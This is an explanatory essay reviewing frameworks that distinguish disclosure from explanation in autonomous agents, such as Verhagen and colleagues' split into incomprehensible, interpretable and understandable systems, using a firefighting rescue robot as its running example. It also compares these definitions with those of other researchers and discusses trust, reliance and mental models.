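# Human understanding of autonomous agents: being told what they do and knowing why

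## What can a person know about an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions toward goals with limited human direction. Examples include programs that support decisions in hospitals and robots that search damaged buildings. People who work with an agent may know what it is doing, because it reports its goals and actions, without knowing why. This gap matters most when the person and agent share a task, which researchers call human-agent or human-AI teaming. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experimental studies of such teams from 2015 to 2025. Performance was the most common topic, followed by trust, then explainability and transparency.

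Firefighting is one field where human-agent teams may soon do real work. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes how the Limburg-Noord fire brigade in the Netherlands first used its exploration and extinguishing robot at a fire on 13 May 2025. The robot went into parts of a burning store that firefighters couldn't enter because of hazardous substances. It was hardly autonomous, since a firefighter steered it by remote control. Steering by camera gets harder in smoke and adds to an already heavy workload, so the brigade would like a robot that can do more by itself.

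Suppose a robot and a firefighter are searching a collapsed house together. The robot might say, "We should search the kitchen," or it might say, "We should search the kitchen because my sensors show two trapped people." Both messages are slightly shortened from *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021). The paper calls an agent interpretable if people can use what it reports while working out the connections for themselves, and understandable if people know the connections too.

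The robot's reason for going somewhere can change what the firefighter should do. In another example from the same paper, the robot heads for the kitchen because nobody has searched it yet. A firefighter who hears only that the kitchen is next cannot tell whether people are trapped there or the room just hasn't been searched. Trapped people would need a stretcher and perhaps a second crew, while a search of the kitchen might wait until someone has looked in the basement.

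### Elements, questions and awareness

Verhagen and colleagues divide what a person might learn about an agent into functional and outward elements. Functional elements are the agent's goals, beliefs, knowledge, perceptions, decisions and actions. ("Belief" here means stored information on which the agent's choices depend, and implies nothing about an inner life.) Outward elements are the developers' reasons for building the agent, its intended users, and the design choices behind it. The kitchen announcement is functional, whereas the fact that the developers had trained firefighters in mind is outward and easy to overlook. The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical robot that gives no safety instructions because it assumes its partner already knows them. A volunteer from next door who didn't know about that assumption could take the robot's silence about a sagging ceiling to mean that the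 ceiling is safe.

A description, such as "the robot is going to the kitchen", is enough to answer a "what" question. Answering "how" and "why" questions takes more reasoning and involves the relations between elements. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), ranks the three kinds of question using an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the "ladder of causation". To answer a "what" question, a person may have to infer unseen events from seen ones, as when a firefighter sees the robot stop at a doorway and concludes that it has detected something. Answering a "how" question requires finding the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. Answering a "why" question requires imagining what would have happened if a past event had been different, such as whether the robot would still have proposed the kitchen if its sensors had shown that the room was empty.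 Miller considers "why" questions the hardest because they require both other kinds of reasoning.

People also tend to ask "why" with an alternative in mind, so an agent can give a reason without answering the question. The firefighter probably wants to know why the kitchen comes before the basement, and "two trapped people" answers that only if the basement is empty or the robot has some reason to put it second.

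Researchers who study how people work with machines describe a person's grip on events as situation awareness, and divide it into three levels. Perception is noticing what is there, comprehension is grasping what it means, and projection is anticipating what comes next. The firefighter perceives that the robot has turned toward the kitchen, comprehends that it has detected people there, and projects that it will look for a way in. Sanneman and Shah, whose framework Verhagen and colleagues discuss, matched the levels to information about what an AI system did, why it did so and what it might do next. Verhagen's group largely agrees, but points out that an agent can announce its next action with or without a reason, so projection does not line up neatly with either sort of message. (Experimenters can test awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions.)

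A mental model is a person's internal picture of how an agent works, which the person uses to predict and direct it. It lasts longer than situation awareness, which concerns the present moment. A firefighter whose model contains the rule "it goes wherever it detects people" can predict the robot's behaviour in a house neither has entered. The rule may predict correctly for weeks and still be wrong. If the robot's goal is to save children first, as in another of the 2021 examples, the rule will fail the first time the robot passes a trapped adult on the way to a child.

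### Needing the robot, trusting it and using it

How much a person has to know about an agent depends on interdependence, or how much the human and agent need each other to complete the task. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, illustrate this with two ways of organising a rescue. If the robot explores the site and the human carries out the rescues, they hardly need to talk. If they explore one building together, both must know who has checked which room, and the human may have to assess the condition of a victim the robot has found. Dependence can be required ("hard"), as when a drone can find victims but needs someone else to carry them, or opportunistic ("soft"), as when either partner could manage alone but they work better together.

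Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following a robot's advice or leaving a search to it. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about a machine influence their trust in it, trust influences their intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent use. For example, an operator may lack the time to switch the machine on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

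Trust and reliance do not always go together. A firefighter may trust a robot's sensors and still search the kitchen in person, because the door is two steps away and instructing the robot would take longer. If the building is full of toxic smoke, the same firefighter may doubt the robot and send it in anyway, because nobody else can go. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, notes that a person with little trust in a system may have no choice but to rely on it.

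*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something similar among students. They trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI systems more often, because these were available at any hour and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. The evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud. A student choosing where to ask a question is under far less pressure than a rescue crew, but the finding does show that people can rely on a system because it is convenient.

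In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, experimenters staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed a robot's directions, although half of them had watched the same robot navigate badly minutes before. This is more direct evidence of reliance than of trust, since people may follow a robot in an emergency because they think well of it or because they have no time to think. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly predict that people will use a system, while those who only watch behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it.

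Appropriate reliance means relying on an agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so more trust or more reliance is not good in itself. Lee and See describe failures of both kinds. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Raees and Papangelis stress that appropriate reliance requires judging each case. A firefighter who always obeys a robot that is right nine times in ten will do fairly well, but will also obey it when it is wrong.

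A stated reason could help here because it gives the firefighter something to check, which a bare proposal to search the kitchen does not. For example, a firefighter who has just sent two colleagues into the kitchen may suspect that the robot's sensors have detected them.

### When the agent gives no reason

When an agent gives no reason for its behaviour, people usually attribute one to it by assigning it beliefs, goals and intentions that would explain what it did. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of a robot entering a burning house. An onlooker will readily assume that it wants to save a victim, but it might equally be going in to measure the heat.

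People have long attributed intentions to things that do not look human. In the 1940s, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people saw intentions in the movements of simple geometric shapes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the strategy behind this the intentional stance. As Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) explain in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett's example was a chess computer. Its physical state is too complicated to use for predicting its moves, and even its designers may be unable to follow its program move by move, so an opponent's best hope is to ask what a rational player would do. A firefighter trying to predict what a complex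 robot will do is in much the same position.

Thellman and colleagues also tested how far people explain a robot's behaviour as they would a person's. They showed 90 students pictures and descriptions of eight kitchen scenes, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. The students judged how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible various explanations of it were. Their judgements of the robot and the human were largely alike, but differed systematically on how well goals and dispositions explained the behaviour. The pictures were still and the robot was humanoid, so the result may not apply to a tracked vehicle in a ruin. The result also does not show that the students believed the robot had a mind, since people can follow a cartoon character's motives without believing the character exists.

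The strategy's weak point is deciding what the robot ought to believe. People give it the beliefs that a sensible being would have in its place, and the sensible being they know best is human. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) observed this in *Do You See what I See?*. Their participants watched a video in which a robot pointed to whichever of two baskets held a ball. An experimenter then drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Eye tracking recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before it pointed, which indicated the basket they expected it to choose. With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 participants who looked at an arm beforehand expected the robot to choose the original basket, as a person would, while expectations were split with a transparent curtain.

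The robot then did the opposite of what a person would do. It pointed correctly through the blackout curtain, or failed behind the transparent one. Only 26% of first predictions were right, but this rose to 64% after one observation and stayed around 70% over the next three trials. In a separate experiment, the researchers told one group in advance what the robot could perceive. That group predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for the uninformed group. With a sample this size, the difference could be due to chance, although the information clearly helped with the blackout curtain. Each percentage is based on a few dozen glances at most. Still, people's initial tendency to expect the robot to perceive as a person would is relevant to rescue work, where a robot may detect body heat through smoke that blinds its partner, or lack a microphone to pick up a cry.

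It is harder to say how general such errors are. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that researchers vary considerably in how they describe and study such attribution.

Telling people more about the agent does not by itself stop them from guessing. If the robot reports that it will save all children first, the firefighter might conclude that it believes the house is full of children. But in Verhagen and colleagues' example, the goal came from a norm that children are the most vulnerable. Verhagen argues that stating the reasons behind an agent's behaviour helps people attribute the right mental states to it. However, the 2021 framework covers only people whose understanding matches the agent. It leaves out those who wrongly believe they understand it, a large group given how readily people supply their own reasons.

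### Explaining a model and explaining an agent

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, has two branches. Data-driven research explains what a trained model does with its input. The rescue robot may contain a neural network that labels part of a heat image as a person, and a researcher in this branch would ask which features of the image led to the label. Goal-driven research explains the actions of an agent that pursues goals over time. A researcher in this branch would ask why the robot proposed the kitchen, and would look for the answer in what the robot had perceived and what it was trying to achieve. A firefighter at the kitchen door may have little use for an explanation of the heat image, even if it is correct.

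Verhagen and colleagues' distinction between interpretable and understandable agents belongs to the goal-driven branch. They drew it for agents that give reasons to human teammates, who are usually not engineers.

Reasons of this kind are easiest to produce when the agent's software already contains them. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2020) describes the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program stores its beliefs and goals as explicit symbols and chooses actions by reasoning over them. The program keeps a log, and an algorithm can search it on request for the beliefs and goals that explain an action. For the kitchen, a belief-based explanation would cite the two people detected there, and a goal-based one would cite the aim of getting victims out. Other agents react directly to what they sense, with no internal model of the world, and many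 of these learn their behaviour by trial and error. Their logs contain no ready-made reasons, so developers must construct the explanation by other means. Sado and colleagues note that some of these methods produce an explanation afterwards that may not follow the process that led to the decision.

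## What separates disclosure from explanation?

Verhagen and colleagues presented their framework for distinguishing interpretable agents from understandable ones at an online workshop in May 2021. They thought researchers had conflated transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability. In a small survey of the literature, they found each term defined at least once as how understandable a system is to people. They proposed reserving two of the terms for what an agent tells people and the other two for what people know as a result.

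### The four definitions

Transparency, or disclosure, means "disclosing the relevant outward and functional system elements to users" so that they can access, analyse and use the information. Explainability, or causal explanation, means clarifying those elements by "providing information about causality and establishing relations with other system elements".

On the user's side, interpretability is the degree to which people can "assign subjective meanings, draw explanations, and gain knowledge" from what the agent discloses. Understandability is the degree to which they know the elements the agent has disclosed and clarified "and the relationships and dependencies between them". If a robot tells a firefighter only that its goal is to save children first, it is interpretable, because the firefighter can find meaning in the goal but has to decide alone why the robot has it. The robot becomes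 understandable once it explains that the goal is based on children's vulnerability and the firefighter grasps this.

Verhagen and colleagues call transparency and explainability active because the agent does something to increase people's knowledge, and they call interpretability and understandability passive because these describe how much people know. The contrast comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which discusses machine-learning models. That paper treats transparency as passive, meaning that people can understand the model as it stands. Verhagen and colleagues call it active because they use the word to mean that the agent tells people something.

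The second pair of labels, objective and subjective, comes from *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, by Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues. They write I_A(X) for how interpretable an object X is to an observer A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Explaining is a function E that turns X into another object X′, ideally one for which I_A(X′) > I_A(X). For example, a program might extract a decision tree from a neural network, because most people find a tree easier to read than numerical weights. Interpretation is subjective because the score depends on the observer. Ciatto and colleagues call explanation objective, since the extraction can run in the same way whoever is looking. Similarly, a robot that adds its latest detection to every announcement will do so whether a fire officer, a neighbour or no one is listening.

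Ciatto and colleagues also require an explanation to be faithful to the original. They accept X′ as an explanation of a model only if the difference in their performance on the same data is below some small threshold δ. Verhagen's group kept the label "objective" but included no such test in their definition. The phrase "information about causality" could imply one, since a false reason gives no information about the real cause. But a robot that gave the same wrong reason every time would still produce perfectly reproducible explanations.

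Some researchers doubt that explainability can be objective. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that whether an explanation makes anything clear depends completely on the audience. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, argue that nobody can say how explainable a system is without naming an audience and a purpose. They cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians wanted to know which data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions they had designed it to support. Most of this is disclosure of outward elements. The clinicians had little interest in having the tool interpret the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same.

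Verhagen and colleagues partly answer this by claiming only that the act of explaining is objective, and accepting that its effect depends on the user's background knowledge and state of mind. But they also recommend that agents fit their explanations to the user. A robot that follows this advice has to estimate what its partner knows before it speaks, so what it says also depends on the partner. The definition of transparency also refers to "relevant" elements, and someone has to judge what is relevant to whom.

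The labels are more convincing as advice to experimenters. A designer can change what the robot says and then measure what people know. If both went by the same name, a researcher could add reasons to a robot's messages and report that it had become more understandable without asking any users.

### Three classes of system

The definitions lead to three classes of system: incomprehensible, interpretable and understandable. An incomprehensible system discloses and clarifies nothing, so people can neither interpret nor understand it. Disclosure can make it interpretable, and causal explanation can then make it understandable. In the collapsed house, a firefighter who hears only the robot's proposal to search the kitchen can guess that it has perceived something urgent there. If the firefighter also hears the reason, they can add the link between that reason and the proposal to their mental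 model of the robot.

In the framework, disclosure must come first, because explaining means clarifying something the agent has already disclosed. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) disagrees, arguing that AI can be explainable without first being transparent. This might happen when a robot works in plain sight. If the firefighter watches it turn toward the kitchen and it says "two people are trapped in there", it has explained an action it never announced. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers information such as decisions and goals, and they leave visual and bodily cues to later work. Their order therefore suits an agent that communicates only in messages better than one whose partner can see it move.

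The claim that people cannot interpret a silent system also seems too strong, since they readily attribute motives to one. But the silent robot gives its partner no information that could correct a bad guess.

Another difficulty is that the definitions describe levels, but the classes are all-or-nothing. Verhagen and colleagues set no threshold for how many links a person must know before a system counts as understandable. If a robot explained its route through a building but not how it chooses between victims, its navigation would be understandable, while its choice of victims would be at best interpretable. The class can also change with the user, since a trained firefighter may follow an explanation that means nothing to a neighbour who is helping. It is therefore safer to apply the three labels to a particular person's grasp of a particular decision than to a whole machine.

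### What "because" adds

Verhagen and colleagues wrote five messages for a simulated rescue, each with and without a reason, to show the difference between disclosing and explaining. The table paraphrases the messages.

| The robot discloses | "Because" adds | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|
| It is going to search the kitchen (decision) | Nobody has searched there yet (knowledge) | The decision depends on what the robot knows about the search so far |
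| The kitchen is empty (perception) | It has just searched the room (action) | The robot's information about the room comes from its own search |
| It will save all children first (goal) | Children are the most vulnerable (norm) | The goal rests on a norm |
| It is carrying a victim, Tom, to the emergency zone (action) | Tom is badly injured (perception) | The action depends on the condition in which the robot found him |
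| Its designers meant it for trained firefighters (intended users) | Robot and firefighter can make up for each other's limitations (development reason) | The choice of users serves the developers' purpose |

The meaning of "because" varies across several of these messages. In those about the kitchen decision and the action of carrying Tom, it introduces a condition that led the robot to act. If somebody had already searched the kitchen, the robot would presumably have gone elsewhere.

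The message about the empty kitchen, by contrast, explains how the robot knows the kitchen is empty, but not why it is empty. The search gave the robot evidence for its belief, but the kitchen would be just as empty if the robot had never gone in. Knowing about the search is still useful to a firefighter, who has more reason to rely on a search just completed than on a glance through the door.

The message about children is harder to classify because the firefighter could read the same words from two different programs. One might rank victims by vulnerability and derive the goal from the ranking. In the other, a developer might have typed in "children first" and a sentence to display when anyone asks why. The norm would then have guided the developer, and "outward element" would be a more accurate term for it.

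The message about trained firefighters gives a purpose. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts asking why planets are round with asking why ball bearings are. The answer for planets is physics, since their roundness has no purpose, but the answer for ball bearings is the designer's purpose in making them round. A statement about a robot's intended users is an answer of the second kind. It is a rather weak explanation, because a robot and an untrained volunteer could also make up for each other's limitations, so it doesn't explain why the designers insisted on training.

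People who ask why somebody did something often expect to hear a purpose. *Intentional policy graphs*, a paper on explaining agents through their intentions, gives the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. If asked why, the cook will probably say they want pasta, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free. The robot's reason for searching the kitchen is like the second answer, because it gives a condition and leaves the firefighter to supply the goal of checking every room. That may be the better choice in a rescue, since both partners know the goal and only the robot may know which rooms remain. When an agent's goals are less obvious, a condition alone could fail to explain why it acted.

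Verhagen and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover all five messages because it includes "relations" as well as causality. They also list several ways to build explanations, including citing the state of the world or a goal, showing that the alternatives would have been worse, and setting out the next actions in sequence. This breadth makes it harder to tell what the user has learned. If users know that the robot went to the kitchen because nobody had searched it, they can work out what would have sent it elsewhere. Knowing that the kitchen is empty "because" the robot searched it instead tells them how far to believe the report.

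Every reason in the table also discloses another fact. "Nobody has searched there yet" would be worth knowing even if the robot were going somewhere else. An explained message therefore contains one more fact than a plain message and links that fact to the original one.

### The effort of working it out

Verhagen and colleagues say that the main difference between interpretability and understandability is the mental effort required. Interpreting takes more effort because people have to infer what the disclosed elements mean and how they are related. When the agent explains how the elements are related, people only need to take in the explanation.

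The 2021 framework credits the idea to Ciatto and colleagues but uses "interpretable" in almost the opposite sense. For Ciatto and colleagues, an object is interpretable if understanding it takes little effort. Their example is road signs, which use symbols so that drivers can grasp them at a glance. In the 2021 framework, a system that is merely interpretable makes people work harder to understand it, so a reader who moves between the two papers could easily mistake praise for criticism.

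People who are left to infer the links may infer the wrong ones, like the firefighter who takes "children first" to mean a house full of children. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* mentions a related danger, that people who see an agent demonstrate only simple abilities may assume it can do nothing more and stop trying to work with it on harder tasks.

Effort does not cleanly separate the two kinds of knowledge, however. An experienced firefighter may hear "we should search the kitchen", remember that it is the only unsearched room and see the reason at once. This firefighter knows the same reason as a colleague who heard the full explanation, and may have understood it faster. Yet the 2021 definition of understandability requires elements that the agent has "disclosed and clarified", so the experienced firefighter does not strictly qualify. The definition classifies knowledge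 by its source as well as its content.

Explanations also take time to read, so Verhagen and colleagues suggest that a search drone should disclose without explaining when its operator is under high workload or time pressure. It should explain when the operator has time to spare or an imprecise mental model of the drone. This is consistent with giving an overloaded operator whatever takes the least effort, if that operator does not need to know the reason for the drone's action. Hearing "kitchen next" takes little effort for someone who will simply follow, but hearing it and then working out why takes much more. The longer message therefore saves effort only for people who would otherwise have tried to work out the reason. Verhagen later gave the risk of information overload as a reason to compare the two styles experimentally.

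Being told how one thing depends on another may also fall short of understanding. Nyrup and Robinson describe someone who has read an authoritative textbook on computers and knows that hard disks store programs and that overheating can break components. This person cannot work out that a computer has stopped because its disk broke, or that it would be wise to look for sources of heat. Nyrup and Robinson would hesitate to say that such a person understands computers. The example applies directly to the 2021 definition, because "overheating can break components" states a dependency. A firefighter could likewise repeat that the robot chose the kitchen because it had detected people, and still be surprised when it heads for the next room with people in it. This firefighter would not meet Nyrup and Robinson's standard, which is being able to draw the inferences that a purpose requires, but might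 meet the 2021 definition's standard of knowing "the relationships and dependencies".

### What people can do with each kind of message

In an extended version of the framework, Verhagen and colleagues connect the classes to six things a person might want to do with an agent. They say disclosure is enough for two of them. A system is controllable to the extent that people can change or overrule its functional elements, and directable to the extent that they can guide its actions. A firefighter who hears that the robot plans to search the kitchen can control it by sending it to the basement instead, or direct it by accepting the plan and telling it to go in first and report whether the room is safe. Knowing the robot's reasons should help people do both better.

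The other four are supposed to require understanding:

- **Contesting** means challenging the system's elements or the relations between them. The firefighter asks why the kitchen comes first when there is a baby trapped in the basement.
- **Predicting** means estimating future or other functional elements. The firefighter expects the robot to go wherever it perceives people.
- **Verifying** means checking that the elements and relations make sense. Verhagen and colleagues have an informal judgement of plausibility in mind and exclude mathematical proof. The firefighter decides that two trapped people are a sound reason for choosing a room.
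- **Tracing** means finding the cause of a decision, goal or belief. The firefighter identifies the sensor detection as what sent the robot to the kitchen.

Disclosure can help people see when they might want to intervene, but to control the robot, they also need it to accept orders. An operator who can read a robot's plans on a screen may have no way to change them. Conversely, an emergency stop works even on a robot that has disclosed nothing.

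### The four claims

Verhagen and colleagues did not test the framework in the 2021 paper. They reduced it to four claims for later experiments:

1. Causal explanation gives people more knowledge of a system, or a more complete mental model of it, than disclosure does.
2. People who know more about a system collaborate with it better, and the team eventually performs better.
3. Disclosure already makes a system controllable and directable, but does not make it contestable, predictable, verifiable or traceable.
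4. Causal explanation makes a system contestable, predictable, verifiable and traceable.

One proposed test is a simulated rescue in which some robots only disclose what they are doing and others also explain why. Experimenters would pause the simulation, ask participants what the robot was doing and why, and compare the answers with the facts. To measure team performance, they could count the victims rescued or the seconds a team needed. Verhagen's group later ran an experiment of this kind.

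The first claim could be true for an uninteresting reason. One sample question asks people why the agent is going to search the kitchen, and those who received the explanation can answer from memory. They were also given an extra fact, so we would expect them to know more. To isolate the value of linking the two facts, an experimenter could add a robot that states them separately, as in "Nobody has searched the kitchen yet. I am going to search the kitchen." If people who heard this did as well as those who heard the facts joined by "because", the benefit would come from the extra fact, or from how easily people supply the link themselves. It would also be fairer to ask about situations that neither message mentioned.

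The second claim depends on whether the extra knowledge matters to the task. For example, a firefighter who learns why the developers chose trained users knows more about the robot, but may not rescue anyone sooner.

Prediction is the weakest part of the third claim. One of Verhagen and colleagues' sample questions is "Which room will the agent search next?" A robot can answer it by announcing that it will search the kitchen, and they count such an announcement as transparency. Their main example of prediction has the same problem. Someone who knows that the robot will save all children first, because children are more vulnerable, can predict that it will concentrate on finding children. But they could predict this from the goal alone, without knowing the reason for it.

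Knowing the reason starts to help when the robot meets a case that its stated goal does not cover. Suppose it finds a frail old man and a healthy young woman, and no children. "Children first" does not indicate whom it will help. A firefighter who believes the goal is based on vulnerability might expect it to choose the old man. That prediction would be reasonable if the robot does rank people by vulnerability, but mistaken if a developer simply typed in the rule about children. Disclosure helps people predict the behavior an agent has announced, and a correct explanation can help them predict what it will do in situations it has not mentioned.

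Contesting and verifying don't always require an explanation either. The firefighter who knows about the baby in the basement can object to searching the kitchen without hearing any reason for it, and anyone with a torch can check the robot's statement that the kitchen is empty. But the firefighter can't dispute the robot's reasoning without hearing it, for instance by pointing out that the two people in the kitchen are colleagues who went in a minute ago. The case for needing an explanation is strongest for tracing, which means finding a cause, but a person who knows the agent well may infer the cause correctly from an announcement alone.

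The 2021 definitions describe each of the six abilities as "the extent to which" people can do something, so all six are matters of degree. According to the third claim, however, disclosure does not enable four of them at all. It would be more plausible, and easier to test, to claim that explanation improves these four abilities more than disclosure does.

The suggested measurements could also mislead. For the third and fourth claims, Verhagen and colleagues propose asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel like I can predict the system's next action". A confident person who has misread the robot would agree strongly, and the questionnaire would count the error as a success. The framework has no class for this person because it excludes people who wrongly believe they understand. Verhagen and colleagues do call the statements examples that need further validation, and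 they prefer objective tests of knowledge for the first claim.

### A shorter definition in 2026

The conclusion of Verhagen's 2026 thesis defines interpretability more briefly, as "the possibility to access, analyze, and exploit disclosed information". This definition replaces the level in the 2021 version with a possibility. It also omits the subjective meanings people assign and the explanations they draw for themselves, which were the source of the extra mental effort.

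The shorter wording almost repeats the definition of transparency, which already includes enabling users to "access, analyze, and exploit" information. Under the 2021 wording, a robot could disclose something without becoming interpretable. For example, a neighbour might read every character of "thermal signature 2, sector K" on its screen and gain nothing. Under the 2026 wording, the result depends on how demanding a reading we give "exploit". If it only requires that people can open and use what is disclosed, any disclosure that meets this condition makes an agent interpretable by definition, which leaves little for an experiment to test.

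A thesis chapter first published in 2022 had already moved in this direction. It describes transparency as letting users access, analyse and exploit information, and adds "interpret" to explain all three. Verhagen probably meant to condense the definition, since the short form appears in a summary of findings and an earlier chapter reprints the 2021 version in full.

Understandability hardly changes. It still means knowing the disclosed and clarified information and the relationships within it. Understandability and interpretability therefore now differ in two respects. An agent is understandable if people know the links within its information, while it is interpretable if people could use the information it discloses, whether or not they have looked at it. A firefighter who remembers everything the robot has announced, but has heard no reasons, has more than the possibility of using that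 information but does not yet understand the robot. The longer definition describes this firefighter better because it includes the knowledge that people gain from disclosure alone.

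## Do other authors and standards mean the same by these words?

Other authors and standards mostly use these words differently. A manufacturer that advertises an "interpretable" robot may mean that engineers can follow its calculations from start to finish, or that it can explain its reasoning in plain words. Verhagen and colleagues would mean that it reports facts and leaves its partner to connect them. A fire brigade choosing a robot would therefore learn little from the label, and would do better to ask what the robot will tell its crew and whether the crew will then know why it acts. The same two questions help compare the definitions that researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers use.

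### Disclosure by companies

The 2021 definition of transparency comes partly from business ethics. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) asked what information companies and public bodies ought to reveal. They note that "transparency" has two incompatible meanings. In management and ethics, it means that information is available because someone chose to disclose it. In computing, a process is transparent if users don't notice it. A programmer might call navigation software transparent because it steers the robot round rubble without the firefighter noticing the software, which is nearly the opposite of what Verhagen's group wants.

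Turilli and Floridi require disclosed information to be true, which the 2021 framework does not. Their example is the accounting firm Andersen, whose work on the finances of the energy company Enron was comprehensible but misrepresented the company's position. They call the results uninformative. A robot with a broken sensor that wrongly reports an empty kitchen would fail their test but could still meet the 2021 definition.

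Turilli and Floridi also want organisations to disclose how they produced their information. Readers of a financial statement can hardly judge a company's conduct without knowing how it collected and interpreted the figures. The robot discloses something similar when it says it knows the kitchen is empty because it has just searched there. Verhagen and colleagues count this as explanation, whereas Turilli and Floridi would count it as part of transparency. The older idea of disclosure therefore already included some of what the 2021 framework moved to its second level.

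### Opening up a trained model

Most of the rival schemes deal with trained models, such as the network that labels the robot's heat images. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) first counted how often "explain", "interpret" and related words appeared in conference papers from 2007 to 2016. Cognitive scientists used these words far more often than researchers in machine learning, language processing or computer vision. They also used them alongside words like "participant" and "task", while the other researchers wrote about models and data. The method is crude, since a paper can contain "explain" without being about explainable AI, but the results suggest that researchers in these fields had different kinds of work in mind.

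Doran and colleagues sorted systems by what users can get from them. An opaque system gives only an answer. Users of an interpretable system can study how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs, as a statistician does by comparing the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system may hide its mathematics, but it supplies words or pictures from which users can work out a reason. For example, a program that classifies a photograph as a factory might also list the objects it found there. The same doctor can be comprehensible to a patient, by saying which test results point to the diagnosis, and interpretable to a colleague, by explaining the technical steps that connect those results to the diagnosis.

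Verhagen and colleagues call this classification quite similar to their own and take "comprehensible" to mean that the system supplies an explanation. But Doran and colleagues make the user responsible for "compiling and comprehending the symbols", which is almost what the user of a merely interpretable system has to do in the 2021 framework. A fourth type that Doran and colleagues propose, the "truly explainable" system, is a better match for an understandable system. It would combine the words or pictures with stored knowledge of how things are related, and give the user a finished line of reasoning. They wanted this type of system because people with different background knowledge can draw different explanations from the same symbols.

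*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, argues that there is no practical need to separate interpretable from comprehensible systems. If nobody can see inside a model, explanations of it will be less accurate, and researchers can record this as lower fidelity, a looser match between explanation and model. That works for a designer comparing methods, but a user may still want to know whether they are looking at the mechanism itself or at somebody's description of it.

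Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define five terms and treat understandability as the most basic. Transparency, in their sense, requires no action by the model and can take three forms. A person may be able to work through the whole model in their head, understand its parts separately, or follow the algorithm behind it. None of these requires the model to disclose anything, so their scheme has no real counterpart to disclosure. Their "explainability" covers anything a model does to clarify how it works. They associate it with explanations that people can understand and that accurately represent the model.

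Verhagen and colleagues complain that this scheme defines interpretability twice, first as the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer and later as the ability to explain. The complaint is fair, because an engineer can make sense of a model that cannot explain anything, and a model can give long explanations that confuse the people who read them.

Ciatto and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing interpretation from explanation, which for them means making something easier to interpret. Neither activity corresponds to learning what an agent does or why. If the robot replaced a cluttered map of its route with a tidy one, it would have explained the map in their sense, but its partner would learn nothing about why it chose that route. They add that people ordinarily use "explanation" for both producing an account and making sense of it, which may be one reason the words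 are hard to distinguish.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, use the words nearly the other way round from the 2021 framework. Their notation starts with a learning algorithm L, trained on records R to predict a target T. Each record has values for a set of features F. In the rescue robot, the records could be heat images, the features could include the temperature and outline of a warm patch, and the target would be whether the patch is a person. An interpretation function I takes all this and returns a representation of L's logic, such as a list of the features that counted most. The explanation E is then:

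E = I(L(R × F, T))

Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and interpretation as what the system supplies to make this possible. Verhagen and colleagues would call the user's ability understandability and what the system supplies explainability. Rosenfeld and Richardson also expect two users to reach different understandings from the same interpretation, but their equation has no term for the user, so it gives both users the same E.

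Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve "transparent" for cases where the representation is easy to understand and its logic is the same as the algorithm's. A robot that announces "kitchen next" is transparent in the 2021 framework but not by their definition, because the announcement contains none of the robot's logic. They also use a separate term, "justification", for reasons meant to show that a decision is right, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. The 2021 framework has no such term, so a robot that only defended its choice well could be counted as having explained it.

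Rosenfeld and Richardson give an example of explanation that would count as disclosure in the 2021 framework. A neural network scores how similar two pictures are, and most people cannot understand how it arrives at the score. Rosenfeld and Richardson say that showing people the two pictures can serve as an explanation, because they can then judge the similarity for themselves. This follows the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who saw explaining as giving people the knowledge they ask for. Similarly, a robot could show the firefighter its heat image of the kitchen. The firefighter could check that there were people in the image without learning how the program had recognised them.

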